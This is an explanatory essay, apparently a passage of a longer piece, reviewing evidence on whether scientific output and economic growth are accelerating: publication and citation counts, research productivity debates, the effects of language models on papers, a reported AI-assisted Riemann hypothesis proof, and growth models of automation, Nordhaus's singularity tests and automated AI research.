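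The counting of papers goes back to Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science. In the 1950s and 1960s he used the papers in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* and the references listed in the 1961 Science Citation Index to conclude that science doubles in size every 10 to 15 years. He summed up his law as "the bigger a thing is, the faster it grows", which describes ordinary exponential growth despite its wording. Price expected the curve to level off eventually because science would run short of people and money.

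### Publications since the seventeenth century

*Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020), which shares its title with an earlier study by Bornmann and Mutz, combined four databases of publications. Dimensions goes back to 1665, Microsoft Academic to 1800, Scopus to 1861 and Web of Science to 1900. A single exponential curve fitted to all four gives growth of 4.10% a year up to 2018, or a doubling every 17.3 years. Curves that change their growth rate at certain dates fit much better. A model with five segments scored best, but the fifth segment, for the Second World War, improved the score so little that the study describes the history in four.

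| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1809–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

The growth rate about doubled at the start of the nineteenth century, then fell, and after 1952 recovered to slightly below its earlier level. Between the middle of the second period and the middle of the last, the total number of publications rose about 500-fold. If growth had been hyperbolic, with a B of 0.55 (Roodman's estimate for world output), the growth rate would have risen about thirtyfold over that time. Even a B of 0.1 would have nearly doubled it. Since 1809 the record looks like exponential growth with a long interruption.

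Bornmann and colleagues connect the fast growth after 1809 with industrialisation, and the slower growth after 1881 with two depressions and two world wars. They estimated these dates from the data, with standard errors of one to six years, and the dates fit the historical events. But they added the historical explanations afterwards and did not test them. They also note that wartime research continued in secret, so part of the slowdown may have been in publishing rather than in knowledge.

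The early part of the record is weak because only Dimensions has usable data before 1805, and the study filled in the other three databases with statistical estimates. The figure of 2.87% therefore depends heavily on how well one database covers old journals. The study also analysed the running total of publications, which changes more smoothly than yearly output and is slow to show a recent change.

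The levelling-off that Price predicted has not appeared either. A plain exponential curve fitted the combined record better than an S-curve did. In Britain, though, which the study estimated separately, growth slowed from a peak of 8.65% a year between 1959 and 1983 to 6.42% since.

Most of the growth seems to come from an increase in the number of scientists. Bornmann and colleagues cite work by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière, who followed the early careers of over 40,000 scientists who began publishing between 1900 and 1998. Scientists put their names on more papers than before, but they also had more co-authors. After adjusting for the number of co-authors, Fanelli and Larivière found that the number of papers per scientist had not increased overall, and had mostly declined.

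### Why references seem to accelerate

The earlier study by Bornmann and Mutz looks like much better evidence of acceleration. They wanted to reach back to 1650 without a database of early publications, so they took 38.5 million publications from 1980 to 2012 and sorted their 756 million references by the year of the work cited. The number of references grew by 0.45% a year for works published up to about 1753, by 2.35% up to about 1926, and by 8.13% up to about 2000. Each rate is at least three times the one before. (After 2000 the numbers fall steeply, because many of the citing publications appeared too early to refer to such recent work.)

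The last of these rates is far too high to be the growth rate of science itself. Bornmann and Mutz also counted publications directly in Web of Science and found growth of only 2.96% a year between 1980 and 2012. They attribute the gap to Web of Science covering only part of the literature and to scientists losing interest in older work.

A little algebra shows how much the second reason can matter. Suppose that publications grow at a rate g, and that the references each work receives shrink at a rate a for every year of its age. In a year T, a work from the year t is T − t years old, so the number of references to works from year t is proportional to

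e^(gt) · e^(−a(T−t))

As t increases, this grows at the rate g + a. If publications grow by 5% a year and works lose 3% of their references with each year of age, references will appear to grow by about 8% a year. The 3% was chosen to reconcile the two studies, but it is a modest assumption.

Ageing at a constant rate cannot explain the two earlier phases, in which references grew more slowly than publications did in the four databases. Older works from those phases would have to receive more references each than newer ones. This could happen if modern authors who cite anything from 1700 mostly cite a few classics, but nobody has shown that it does. Either way, the rise from under 1% to over 8% reflects the habits of recent authors at least as much as the growth of science.

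### Storing, sending and computing information

Information technology has grown much faster than the scientific literature. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) adds up the capacity of 60 analogue and digital technologies from 1986 to 2007.

| Capacity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 58% | 1.5 years |
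| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 2.8 years |
| Storage | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Broadcasting | 6% | 11.9 years |

By 2007 the world could store about 300 billion billion bytes, or 61 CD-ROMs per person. Storage grew 23% a year, or about 77-fold over the 21 years to 2007, while the scientific literature, at its post-war rate of 5.08% a year, grew less than threefold.

Hilbert and López adjusted these figures for optimal compression, so inefficiently coded files do not inflate them. But they measured capacity, which is the same whether a disk holds a new theorem or a duplicate video. The growth rates are averages for the whole period, so they cannot show whether growth sped up during it.

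### More researchers for the same growth

If knowledge feeds on itself, each researcher should achieve more as knowledge accumulates. The best-known evidence suggests the reverse. The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an identity:

growth rate of a technology = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. It then calculates research productivity by dividing the rate of technological progress by the number of researchers.

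Their clearest example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* explains the calculation, in which this doubling amounts to growth of about 35% a year. If the number of researchers in 1971 is one unit, research productivity that year was 35% per unit. By 2014 the industry employed 18 units and chips were still improving by 35% a year, so research productivity had fallen by about 7% a year, to 35/18, or just under 2% per unit. To keep Moore's law going, the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years. There were some 21 doublings of transistor numbers in those 43 years, and each needed about 14% more researchers than the one before.

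In farming and in the economy as a whole, research effort has also risen without speeding up growth. American crop yields grew by a steady 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the United States economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, yet total factor productivity (TFP) grew more slowly in the 2000s than in the 1930s. Research productivity, measured as TFP growth divided by research effort, fell by a factor of 42.

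These results do not rule out acceleration. If the chip industry had hired researchers even faster, chips would have improved faster. But if each doubling takes 14% more researchers than the last, the growth rate can keep rising only if the research workforce grows at an ever higher rate. World population growth has been slowing for more than half a century, so the number of human researchers cannot keep growing that way for long.

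### Objections to the falling-productivity result

The agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object to how Bloom and colleagues connect research to its results. The identity assumes that this year's research raises productivity immediately and permanently, but farm research takes many years to have its full effect, which eventually wears off. For example, pests adapt to a resistant crop variety, so breeders have to develop a new one just to stop yields from falling.

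Suppose that useful knowledge loses 15% of its value every year, a common assumption in studies of industrial research. A stock of 100 units then needs 15 units of new research a year to stay the same size. If research doubles to 30 units a year, the stock rises towards 200 and levels off. In this model, a constant number of researchers eventually produces no growth, even though each is as productive as before. Bloom and colleagues would record the same history as a collapse in research productivity.

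Alston and Pardey accept the basic trend. When they rebuilt the figures for the whole economy from different data, they found that growth per unit of research fell by a factor of 38 between 1935 and 2005. But they object to calling this a decline in the productivity of researchers. That objection matters less for the question of whether knowledge is accelerating, because on both accounts steady growth takes more and more research.

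A second objection is that the trend in research productivity depends on whether growth is measured in absolute amounts or percentages. According to an OECD chapter, American corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year between 1980 and 2008, while research effort stayed roughly constant. Yields started near 100 bushels, so as they rose, the same yearly gain shrank from 1.5% to about 1%. Bloom and colleagues would say that ideas became harder to find, while someone who counts bushels would say that researchers were as productive as ever. Neither scale is obviously right, but the claim that economic growth is accelerating is about percentages.

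Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) most directly challenge the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Their paper, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, uses 45 years of American companies' patents to measure ideas instead of inferring them from growth. They found that patents per unit of research input rose, while the connection between a company's patents and its productivity growth held fairly steady. The growth that companies achieved apart from their patents declined.

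Asterisk gives figures from a 2025 version of the study. The average company's patents per dollar of research spending had risen by an estimated 50% since 1977, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no rise at all. Breakthrough patents per dollar had tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. The telephone and frozen food both meet this test. But the average patent's stock market value had fallen. Asterisk blames markets in which the most innovative companies can no longer grow at the expense of the rest.

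Patents are legal claims, and companies can change what they choose to patent. The breakthrough measure partly addresses this problem, though it relies on the wording of patents. If Fort and colleagues are right, useful ideas have kept pace with the enormous growth in research spending, but the economy has been getting less out of them. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, considers what this means for hopes that large numbers of AI researchers will speed up growth. They would be enough to do so if a shortage of ideas is holding growth back, but perhaps not if the obstacle lies elsewhere.

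### More papers since ChatGPT

All of these records end before AI could do much research. The newer data mostly concern writing. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 2018 to June 2024. They dated each author's adoption of a language model from the first abstract that showed a model's word patterns, then compared the author's later output with that of similar authors who showed no sign of using one. Adopters posted 36% more papers on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (social sciences).

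Selection may explain some of this. Authors in a productive spell may be more likely to try new tools, and posting more papers gives more chances to detect their use. The largest gains, from 43% to 89%, went to researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions. This suggests that the models mostly saved people the work of writing in a second language, which is useful but different from speeding up discovery.

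The papers also became harder to judge. More complex prose was associated with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference for papers written without a language model, but a worse chance for papers written with one. Reviewers had been able to treat careful writing as a rough sign of careful research, but the models made careful writing easy to produce.

Journal submissions have since surged. Dahl (2026), in *Is Growth Always Good News*, reported that journals using ScholarOne, a widely used submission system that Dahl manages, received 33% more manuscripts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after a 17% increase the year before. Taken at face value, these figures show growth far above the 5% of the post-war literature, at a rate that nearly doubled in a year. But submissions rose 81% at the smallest journals, those with fewer than 15 a quarter, and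 only 20% at the largest. Editors also rejected 2.49 papers without review for every acceptance in 2025, up from 1.69 in 2022. A rejected paper often goes to another journal, where it counts as a new submission.

Counts of preprints, which mostly avoid this double counting, show a much smaller change. An analysis on the economics blog paulgp found that annual growth in arXiv preprints rose from 14% in 2022–2024 to 19% in 2024–2026 in economics, and from 9% to 14% in statistics. In machine learning, where one might expect the largest effect, growth was 18% in both periods. According to the same analysis, dating papers by their latest revision instead of their first posting produces a false recent surge.

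The content of papers has changed even less than their number. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines. Of 14,484 common words, 796, including "underscore", became markedly more frequent after 2022. Most other trends, such as the range of topics and the use of technical terms, continued much as before. This is evidence against a sudden change in how scientists write and what they write about. It is weaker evidence about discovery, because papers can report major and minor results in the same vocabulary, and because the data end before the 2026 models.

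Price's method works only if a paper represents about as much research as it used to. Language models have made that doubtful, so a sharp rise in publications after 2022 is no longer good evidence of faster science.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

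The proof first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that the Lean community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that an outside mathematician's computer checks confirmed both versions. The second version proves the same theorem but is more than 200 times shorter, so a measure of knowledge based on the quantity of text would have shown a huge loss within a week.

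The proof is a real discovery, not just more output. Generations of mathematicians had failed to find one, and many theorems that had assumed the hypothesis are now proven unconditionally. The result shows that AI can help produce knowledge that people had been unable to reach on their own.

It is much harder to get a growth rate from proofs of open problems, because even several in one year would give only a starting point. A list of problems fixed in advance would allow a fair count of how many are solved each year. Mathematics may also be a poor guide to other subjects. A proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can check it in days, whereas a new drug or crop must go through years of trials.

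Bloom and colleagues calculate research productivity by dividing results by research effort. When a machine does part of the research, its computing has to count as effort too. AI companies have been multiplying their spending on computing, so research productivity could keep falling even if discoveries came much faster.

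## Why faster computing need not speed up the whole economy

Computing has become trillions of times cheaper since 1940, but American economic growth has stayed at about 2% a year. Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive.

An economy also needs food, buildings, energy and human work, and faster computing does not automatically provide more of them. Growth theory describes two main ways faster computing could still speed up the rest of the economy. Computers could replace people in producing goods and services or in producing ideas.

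### How easily one thing replaces another

Economists measure how easily one thing replaces another by the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which the ratio of two quantities changes when the ratio of their prices changes by 1%. Suppose a household spends $50 a month on chicken and $50 on beef, and the price of chicken halves. With an elasticity of 2, the ratio of chicken to beef it buys quadruples, so it now spends twice as much on chicken as on beef. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ratio rises to only 1.4 times its old level, and chicken falls to about 41% of the bill. With an elasticity of exactly one, the household still spends equal amounts on each. Left and right shoes have an elasticity near zero, because a cheap left shoe is no use without a right one.

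Companies face the same choice between computers and workers. If the elasticity is above one, computers take a growing share of costs as they get cheaper. If it is below one, their share shrinks even as companies use far more computing.

### Growth when machines can replace labour

Nordhaus builds this choice into a standard model of growth. Output Y comes from capital K, whose productivity is A, and from labour L:

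Y = F(A·K, L)

Capital here means information capital, such as computers and software, and "labour" stands for every other input. Output then grows at the rate

growth of Y = α·(growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α)·growth of L

where α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital, A·K, rises by 1%. In a competitive economy, α equals capital's share of income. An input that earns 3% of income therefore adds only 1.5 percentage points to growth, even if its effective quantity grows by 50% a year.

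People reinvest a fraction s of output Y in new capital, so the capital stock K grows at the rate s·Y/K, ignoring wear and tear. Whether growth speeds up depends on how α changes as effective capital becomes plentiful.

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one, capital's share of income, α, falls towards zero, and continued improvements in computers add less and less to growth. Output growth falls towards the growth rate of labour, and income per person stops rising.

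If the elasticity is exactly one, α stays constant. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so one growth rate g can stand for both:

g = α·(growth of A + g) + (1 − α)·growth of L

Solving for g gives

g = growth of L + α/(1 − α)·growth of A

If α is one third, labour is constant and capital productivity rises by 10% a year, output grows by 5% a year, which is fast, but the growth rate does not increase over time.

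If the elasticity is above one, α rises towards one, and output becomes almost proportional to effective capital: Y = c·A·K, where c is a constant. Output per unit of capital, Y/K, is then c·A. If A grows at a constant rate h, so does Y/K, and so does the growth rate of capital, s·Y/K. The growth rate of output becomes

growth of Y = h + s·c·A₀·e^(ht)

where A₀ is the starting value of A. The second term grows exponentially, so output follows a double exponential, and growth eventually passes Nordhaus's threshold of 20% a year.

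Nordhaus ran a simulation to check that this result was not a mistake or relevant only in the very distant future. He held labour constant, let capital's productivity rise by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. It takes this long because the elasticity is only slightly above one. In the usual form of this model, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is proportional to (A·K/L)^0.2, so effective capital per worker has to rise 32-fold to double the ratio. If effective capital per worker grows by 15% a year, that takes about 25 years.

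Wage growth also accelerates in the simulation, reaching 200% a year by year 80. Capital and labour are good but imperfect substitutes, so each worker becomes more valuable as capital becomes abundant. With these numbers, wages are proportional to Y^0.8. When output rises tenfold, labour's share of income falls by about 37%, but wages still rise more than sixfold.

This result depends on labour remaining at least slightly different from machines. Trammell and Korinek's review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025) shows that if robots are perfect substitutes for workers, extra capital does not raise wages, and wages can even fall. Suppose investors can buy either tools for workers or robots that work alone. If robots improve quickly, investors move money out of tools until both earn the same return, which leaves workers with fewer tools. If tools and other equipment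 earn a third of income in the part of the economy that employs people, wages fall unless productivity there grows at least half as fast as robots improve.

Once the elasticity is high enough, the economy can keep growing without better technology, because people can turn saved output into more machines, though not into more workers. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect that if AI could do every economically valuable task, output growth would rise towards the rate at which the world accumulates computing power, which they put at 20–30% a year. That would be just enough to reach Nordhaus's threshold.

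Trammell and Korinek add that robots do not have to improve quickly for this to happen eventually. If a robot that can do any job costs a fixed amount to build and wages keep rising, the robot will one day be cheaper than a worker. This argument gives a reason to expect very fast growth at some point, but it is consistent with that point being centuries away.

### Baumol's cost disease and its reverse

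What people buy can also affect growth, and in the 1960s the economist William Baumol described how it could slow an economy down. A string quartet takes four players as long to perform as it did two centuries ago, but the players' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity is rising. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people go to concerts anyway, a growing share of their spending goes to activities whose productivity hardly rises, and average growth slows. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

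Nordhaus calls the reverse "cost euphoria". Imagine an economy that makes only information and handicrafts, and let productivity grow at rate h₁ in information and h₂ in handicrafts. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two for consumers, the ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts grows at the rate

(σ − 1)·(h₁ − h₂)

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between information and handicrafts, is below one, the price of information falls faster than the quantity people buy rises. Handicrafts then come to account for most spending, and the economy has the cost disease. If σ is above one, information comes to account for most spending instead.

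Even if falling prices shift spending toward computers, economic growth rises slowly. In 2000, computers made up about 2% of American consumption, and their prices were falling by about 10% a year relative to other goods. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1.25, the ratio of spending on computers to spending on other goods grows by 2.5% a year. Computers' share would then reach 2.6% after a decade, which Nordhaus says is almost exactly what happened. The increase added only 0.06 percentage points to growth. At that pace, computers would need more than 150 years to reach half of spending.

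The euphoria also cannot produce a singularity by itself. Total consumption grows at the spending-weighted average of h₁ and h₂, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. If information improves by 10% a year and handicrafts not at all, growth approaches 10% but never exceeds it. The production model has no such ceiling because information capital helps to make more information capital, whereas in the consumption model people only consume the information.

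### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case for slow acceleration. It divides production into many tasks that either people or machines can perform, and sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Every task is a "weak link", because output cannot exceed what the scarcest task allows. A restaurant that takes orders instantly still needs someone to cook. As evidence for a low elasticity, the paper cites the fall in computers' share of American business income from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, while computing power grew enormously.

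Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of national output. If σ is the elasticity between tasks, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table gives the resulting gains for software, which makes up about 2% of American output, and for half of all human work, which makes up about a third.

| Elasticity between tasks | Infinitely productive software | Infinite productivity in half of all work |
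|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

At Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity in half of all human work would produce a one-time rise in output of a little under a fifth. If machines took over 95% of tasks with infinite productivity, output would rise about 3.6-fold, and growth would then fall back to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%. But the results are very sensitive to the elasticity, and the gains grow without limit as it approaches one.

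Jones and Tonetti also use the model to explain past growth. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, and that the economy benefited mainly from moving more tasks to machines. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, growth in total factor productivity (TFP) up to 2023 would have been at least 87% lower. However, these figures rest on a weak measurement, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks businesses had automated in each period. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap in annual improvement between machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

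They project future growth by assuming that automation speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% by 2075, so an acceleration could be underway but too slow to notice. If the whole economy instead starts to behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. One such link in research is that people still decide which matrix to invert, even though computers can do the inversion extremely fast (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*).

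Critics mostly accept the mechanism but dispute how fast automation will proceed. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that even the fastest scenario has growth of only 13% in 2040, and expects at least 30% by then because automation will come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks views about bottlenecks explain most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers. Jones and Tonetti base their pace of automation on periods when no machine could do most cognitive work, so their dates are less reliable than their explanation of why partial automation adds less to growth than expected.

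A related argument is that people keep inventing new tasks, so machines that have mastered today's jobs will still have more to learn. Nordhaus replies, much as Trammell and Korinek do, that humans have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, so a machine that had all of them could do the new tasks as well.

### The route through research

AI could also speed up growth by doing research. Most models of this start from an equation that Jones published in 1995:

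dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The equation contains two drags on research. With λ below one, twice as many researchers produce less than twice as many ideas because they duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". The other drag is β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, as it did in the model of population growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

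growth rate of A = δ·L^λ·A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as A rises. Technology can grow steadily only if the research workforce keeps growing, in which case technology grows λ/β times as fast as the workforce. This is consistent with Bloom and colleagues' finding that steady progress has taken more and more researchers.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that A measures how efficiently AI software uses computing power. If C is the amount of computing, the number of virtual researchers is C·A. Putting this in place of L gives

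growth rate of A = δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

This has the same form as g = k·y^B, with B equal to λ − β. If λ is greater than β, growth is hyperbolic even with a fixed number of chips. For example, if λ is 0.75, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of researchers and multiplies their effective work by 2^0.75, or about 1.7. If β is 0.5, ideas become 1.4 times harder to find, so growth speeds up by 19%. If β is 1, ideas become twice as hard to find, and growth slows by 16%.

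Everything therefore depends on whether λ/β is above one. Trammell and Korinek collect several estimates.

| Field | Estimate of λ/β |
|---|---|
| Whole economy | about 1/3 |
| Whole economy, if average researcher ability had not fallen | about 3/5 |
| Computer chips | about 5 |
| AI software | above 1 |

The second estimate corrects for the possibility that research drew in less able people as it expanded. AI would avoid this problem because a company can run many copies of its best model. The estimate for chips is high because chips improved five times as fast as the industry's research workforce grew. But it assumes that chipmakers gained nothing from ideas in other industries. The software estimate also leaves out other inputs, such as the growing amount of computing that researchers used for experiments. Both estimates may therefore be too high.

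The whole-economy estimates are too low for an explosion from automated research alone. But better technology also raises output, and people can invest the extra output in machines that do more research. If capital earns a constant share α of income, Trammell and Korinek's condition for hyperbolic growth becomes

λ/β > 1 − α

With α at one third, λ/β has to exceed two thirds, so both whole-economy estimates, 3/5 and 1/3, still fall short. Automating production would make an explosion through research much easier, because it would raise α and so lower this threshold. The estimate of 3/5 would pass if α rose above 40%, and the estimate of 1/3 would pass if α rose above two thirds.

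*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in a model of several research fields that feed into one another. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, completely automating software research and automating 5% of work elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. That result depends on full automation of software research, which companies have not achieved. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* breaks the question into three feedback loops and gives the research group's rough judgement of the odds that each could sustain acceleration alone: 50% for AI software, 65% for chip design and technology, and 80% for building more chips.

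These models all assume that making AI more efficient is equivalent to adding researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, if so, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates how many research tasks AI can do from how much work it does per unit of computing. A company that cuts the cost of running its current model to a tenth gets much more help with tasks the model can already do, but may gain little on tasks that require an important ability the model lacks.

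Existing feedback between AI and AI research is also only weak evidence that an explosion has begun. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes this kind of feedback from "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would speed up even if companies stopped adding people and computing power. Since companies are still adding both very quickly, faster progress today cannot show that AI progress would accelerate without those additions.

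Even without a self-sustaining explosion, automated research could cause a large temporary boost. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. If the stock of chips keeps growing as fast as it has, research could expand rapidly for years, even with λ/β at one third.

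### How long each round of improvement takes

The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system cannot help with research until somebody has designed, trained and tested it. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a mathematical singularity is possible.

If every generation takes six months, only 20 generations fit into ten years. Twenty finite improvements add up to a finite total, however large each one is. The same holds for any minimum generation time, even one second. Ability can therefore become infinite at a finite date only if infinitely many generations occur before then.

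In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a case in which faster computers would keep speeding up their own improvement. Suppose that AIs doing computer research double the speed of computers in two years. Because they run on those computers, they then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

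A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the nth generation takes 12/n months, successive generations take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, but their total still grows without limit, so there is no singularity. Ord's theorem requires both that the generation times add up to a finite number and that the improvements add up to infinity. If the generation times shrink fast enough, the improvements could even get smaller each time, as long as their total had no limit.

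Ord thinks the time between AI generations probably cannot approach zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it good at research, and such gains would soon run out. Training a better model takes months, and replacing the most advanced machines for printing chips can take decades. He therefore considers it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Progress would accelerate while AI shortened the time between generations, then continue at a fast but constant growth rate, and finally level off. If each generation improved AI by 10%, cutting the generation time from six months to one would raise growth from 21% to 214% a year, where it would stay as long as neither the generation time nor the improvement changed.

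This is a strong argument against infinite ability at a finite date, but not against an economic singularity. It also suggests measuring generation times, which Ord proposes governments could require leading AI companies to report. Falling times would show that the loop was getting faster. If they stopped falling, that would show that the most explosive phase was ending.

### Energy, materials and slow experiments

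Machines need energy and materials, which is an obvious objection to runaway growth. Nordhaus replies that both can shrink relative to output. For example, ENIAC, an early electronic computer, used about ten trillion times as much energy per calculation as a desktop computer in the 2010s. But computation is an unusually favourable example, because the matter needed to represent a number can fall enormously, while a house or a meal cannot shrink in the same way.

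Trammell and Korinek offer a more general reply. Natural resources account for less than 5% of income, a share that is not clearly rising, and people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight. In their model with a fixed supply of land, output in a fully automated economy grows at the rate of technological progress divided by land's share of income. If that share is 5% and technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 20% a year. The scarcity of land prevents growth from rising further, but the economy still reaches Nordhaus's threshold.

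That calculation assumes that land's share stays at 5%. If resources are hard to replace, their share will rise as machines multiply, and growth will eventually slow. Studies find that businesses can do little to replace energy in the short run but much more over longer periods. Growiec and Prettner list power supply, electric grids, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturisation as possible brakes, but assume for their model that investment will overcome them. That assumption may be reasonable over decades, but a shortage of power stations could matter a great deal over the six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulation.

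Research may also depend on steps that extra researchers cannot speed up, such as crop trials, and researchers often have to finish one experiment before they can plan the next. Trammell and Korinek describe an extreme version in which adding researchers can push technology's growth rate toward a maximum but never past it. Existing evidence cannot rule this out, because Bloom and colleagues' data give only the ratio λ/β, so both numbers could be substantial or both could be close to zero. If λ is close to zero, millions of virtual researchers would achieve little more than the present workforce. The main reply is that better technology may raise the maximum, for instance by replacing some physical experiments with simulations, but nobody knows by how much.

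AI research is also slowed by its need for computing power to run experiments and data for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that a growing economy could pay for more of both. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not prevent a singularity if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Their finding partly assumes what is in dispute, because sceptics doubt that automation will advance that fast.

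Shorter-lived profits could also limit growth. A company that invents a better process profits from it only until someone invents a better one. If AI made inventions arrive ever faster, each would earn money for a shorter time, and companies might stop investing in research before growth exploded. This applies mainly to research done for profit, so governments could weaken the effect by funding research themselves.

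The two routes to faster growth would also look different in economic statistics. In Nordhaus's simulation, capital's share of income rises for decades before runaway growth begins, so statisticians would have plenty of time to notice. Trammell and Korinek warn that a take-off that began in automated research could be almost invisible in economic data until shortly before it transformed the economy.

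## Nordhaus's tests on the national accounts

If machines cause a jump in growth, it must eventually appear in the national accounts, the official statistics of what an economy produces and who earns the income. Nordhaus used his model of substitution between machines and labour to work out what American accounts should look like on the way to an economic singularity, then checked whether they did. Of his six tests, two gave weakly positive results and four were negative or ambiguous. When he extrapolated the two positive results, growth of 20% a year was about a century or more away.

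The list of tests changed between versions of the paper. Futurism, a technology news site, described seven indicators, including falling prices of capital goods, and reported that the economy met two of them. A summary in the online discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* also includes wage growth, which accelerates in the model but had actually slowed. It has not sped up since. Real hourly pay rose by only 0.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

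The 2017 draft sets out six tests in detail. *Tracking the economic singularity*, a monthly tracker of economic indicators from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, lists the same six for the version published in 2021 and updates three of them. In the introduction to that version, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), Nordhaus calls the conclusion "tentative" and says the tests can give "early warning signs". The published tests describe an economy before ChatGPT, because the spreadsheet of capital stocks in *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) dates from 2014 and the main productivity spreadsheet from 2019.

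Nordhaus also looked for "cost euphoria", in which consumers spend a growing share of their money on goods that are rapidly getting cheaper. He compared prices and spending for up to 90 categories of American consumption since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. His six main tests concern production, because growth in his model can explode only if substitution in production is easy.

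### Whether machines replace labour easily

Growth takes off in the model only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one. Economists can estimate the elasticity by looking at how capital's share of income changes as businesses use more capital per worker. If the share rises, capital seems to be replacing labour easily and the elasticity is above one; if it falls, the elasticity is below one.

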